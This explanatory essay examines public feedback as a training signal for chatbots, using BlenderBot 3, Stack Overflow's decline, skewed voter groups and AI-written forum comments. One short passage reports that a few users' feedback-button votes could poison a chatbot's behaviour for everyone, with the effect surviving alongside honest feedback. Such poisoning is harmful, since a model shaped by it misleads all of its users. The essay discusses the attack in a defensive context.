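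Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter version also suggest that users' reactions contributed less to the improvement than crowdworkers' labels and safety datasets did. Xu and colleagues measured how closely the model's replies overlapped with replies written by experts. The score was 16.5 before training on the new data, 16.8 with a reward model built only from users' reactions, and 17.5 with one that also used crowdworkers' labels and safety datasets. Training directly on the reactions, without a reward model to extend them to unrated replies, lowered the score to 15.2.

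For the full-size model, Xu and colleagues used the combined reward model to label replies as good or bad, then trained the chatbot to imitate the good ones and avoid the wording of the bad ones. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%. Real users also gave it a thumbs up more often (3.5% of replies instead of 2.1%) and a thumbs down slightly less often (1.4% instead of 1.6%). This is good evidence that conversations with the public can improve a chatbot, even when many users are hostile. It doesn't show that the public's ratings could improve one without paid labels, because Xu and colleagues didn't train a full-size model without them.

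The reward also did little for safety. In the most hostile conversations, the smaller chatbot gave safe replies 64% of the time before training with the reward and 60% afterwards. The figure rose above 99% once the researchers added examples of changing the subject when a conversation turned unsafe. The chatbot then changed the subject too often, so they also added examples of when not to.

### A few users can change a model for everyone

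Trolls like those in Ju and colleagues' benchmark make a model worse in general, but an attacker may have a specific aim. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel and colleagues, 2025) found that people with only ordinary access to a chatbot and its feedback buttons could change how the model behaves for all its users. A few hundred examples had a measurable effect, which persisted when the researchers mixed in honest feedback.

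Large numbers of honest users don't necessarily make community feedback safe. They may not outvote an attacker, because most of their ratings concern other subjects. Developers can limit how much any one account counts, but they also need to check a newly trained model for unintended changes.

### When a small group casts most of the votes

Sincere feedback can still be unrepresentative, because most people give little or none. BlenderBot 3's website had a banner saying that feedback could help improve the system, yet only 31% of users ever rated a reply. Users gave ratings in 19% of conversations and rated about 4.5% of the chatbot's replies. The rate of Love reactions in Meta AI is even lower.

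People who give feedback also differ from those who don't. Users in BlenderBot 3's standard conversations gave a thumbs up to 2.6% of replies, compared with 1.5% in adversarial ones, so friendly users had more influence over what counted as good. Stack Overflow's reputation rules prevent newcomers from voting, though newcomers may be the best judges of whether a beginner can follow an answer. Datasets like SHP don't identify voters, so they can't be used to measure how much voters differ from readers in general.

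The gap can reverse a result. In this invented forum, readers choose between a terse, technical answer (A) and a longer explanation (B).

| Group | Readers | Share who vote | Votes | Share who prefer A | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 500 | 40% | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Occasional readers | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Everyone | 10,500 | 2.9% | 300 | 32% | 190 |

Answer A gets 63% of the votes, although only 32% of readers prefer it. The regulars make up less than 5% of the readership and cast two thirds of the votes. A reward model fitted to these votes would put A about 0.5 points ahead, whereas one fitted to a fair survey of readers would put it 0.7 points behind. These percentages would stay the same if the forum grew tenfold, so collecting more votes wouldn't help.

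A forum that knew how often each group votes could correct this by counting each occasional reader's vote 40 times as much as a regular's. That would give A its true 32% if the few occasional readers who vote resemble those who don't. The result would be less precise, because it would depend mostly on 100 votes.

However, regulars may deserve their influence. If they prefer A because they can see that B contains a mistake, the unweighted vote gives the better label. But they are poor guides to what a beginner needs explained.

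### The decline of Stack Overflow

The supply of new votes also depends on people continuing to post. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts of new Stack Overflow questions from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's launch) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
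| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts change over time because the database leaves out deleted questions. PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, and a later query found 1,175. Older months have had longer to lose questions, so the real decline is probably steeper than the counts show.

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow each month had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT was released. Users commonly blame the site's culture, especially moderators who close questions quickly and a harsh tone towards beginners. But if the number had kept falling at its average rate between 2014 and late 2022, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The decline sped up after 2022, and chatbots are the obvious explanation.

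Studies that try to isolate ChatGPT's effect on forums mostly cover the period soon after its launch. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. It estimated a 16% fall in weekly posts on Stack Overflow. Later estimates for the site include 14% and 25%.

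Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. They compared 26 Reddit advice communities with 90 hobby communities in the same months. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1%, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any fall larger than 3.4%. They then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because trends in different kinds of communities were already diverging.

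This is a strong objection to the early estimates, but it can't easily explain a 99% fall in under four years. It does show that the decline isn't universal. People still take their questions to Reddit, perhaps because they also want contact with other people. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) notes another limit of Stack Overflow studies. Researchers can't tell which members used ChatGPT, so they can link changes to its launch but not directly to its use.

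In its defence, Stack Overflow says the questions have become harder. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says that 64% of developers it surveyed visit less often for simple questions, and that developers also report asking more advanced ones and checking AI answers there. Research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, described by Knowledge at Wharton, partly supports this. In the months after ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

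That early rise can't have lasted. It added about 1,700 questions a month, which implies that roughly 43,000 a month combined topics in new ways. By December 2025, the site was receiving only 4,166 questions a month in total. Those may be better training material, but there were about 96% fewer of them than when ChatGPT launched.

Researchers disagree about who is leaving online forums. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by Du, Li and colleagues. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half, while the core of regulars barely changed. But according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), Kenny Ching followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high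 reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

Either pattern would make the votes a worse training signal. If experts leave, fewer voters can recognise a wrong answer. If newcomers leave, the regulars' share of the vote grows. In the invented forum, losing 90% of the occasional readers would leave the regulars with 200 of the remaining 210 votes.

### AI-written posts in community data

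Chatbots write some of the comments that remain on forums. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran an AI-text detector on 9 million long comments posted in 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024. AI text was rare overall but reached 6.3% of comments in r/askscience and 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice in July 2023. The highest figure was 8.5%, in r/teenagers, but the detector had flagged comments there even before ChatGPT's launch. These earlier comments were often repetitive and unpunctuated. La Cava and colleagues attribute them to older tools, but some may be false positives.

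About 2% of active users produced all the detected AI text. These estimates are deliberately conservative, and a slightly looser threshold doubled them. La Cava and colleagues cite other research that put the AI-written share of posts at about 2.5% on Reddit up to July 2024 and roughly 40% on Medium and Quora.

Ibrahim and Zaki studied Reddit up to November 2025 and found that the AI-written share of posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities between 2021–22 and 2024–25. They found no such difference in comments, but their detectors often missed AI comments. One of these detectors, which La Cava and colleagues had used, did little better than chance on replies by DeepSeek-V3 and the newer GLM-5.2. More recent AI comments may therefore go largely undetected.

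Readers seem not to mind AI comments, or not to notice them. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of AI and human comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. Only 26 showed a clear difference, and AI comments scored higher in 25 of them. The AI comments were also longer, and the comparison didn't control for topic or author, so the higher scores may not reflect a preference for AI writing.

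A dataset built like SHP would include these comments and their scores. If 9% of comments are AI-written and pairs form at random, 17% of preference pairs contain at least one. When the AI comment is the preferred one, the reward model learns to favour a chatbot's style, and a model trained on that reward writes more of it. Users then paste its answers into the forum, where they can enter the next dataset. DGRO could be even more exposed, because many similar AI replies would raise the acceptance density around themselves even with no votes.

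Human votes on AI text can be useful, since preference data works best when it concerns a model's own output. But the developer doesn't know which comments came from a model, or which model. AI text also makes the forum less valuable as an independent source of knowledge. If a chatbot's plausible mistake wins votes from people who can't check it, training on those votes teaches the next model the same mistake. Stack Overflow has launched a test version of a site where AI agents share knowledge and verify solutions, so the feedback there may not come from people.

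### More feedback, but in private

Chatbots may already collect more feedback than forums ever did. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users amounts to 560,000 people implies about 800 million users. If each user received one reply a week and reacted to one reply in a thousand, ChatGPT would collect 800,000 reactions a week and, in under five months, more than the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs that Wang and colleagues used, though developers learn less from a reaction than from a pair. Most people probably receive more than one reply a week, and their follow-up messages contain feedback too.

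The loss of public data therefore needn't slow down the companies that run popular chatbots, but mostly affects everyone else. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* warned in 2023 that private conversations would limit the open data that people and models could learn from. Meta released about 5.9 million messages and 154,000 pieces of feedback from BlenderBot, partly because academic researchers had no access to data from commercial chatbots. Outsiders can also check public data for faults. Anyone can check how SHP's timing rule affects its labels, but only OpenAI can examine the ratings that went into the GPT-4o update.

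Private feedback also comes from one person at a time. On Stack Overflow, as KIberblick notes, later readers could see an answer's date, its downvotes and any comment warning that it no longer worked with a new version. Another programmer could correct an insecure answer years after the asker had accepted it. In a private chat, no one else sees the answer, so only the asker can report a mistake, and they asked because they didn't know the answer.
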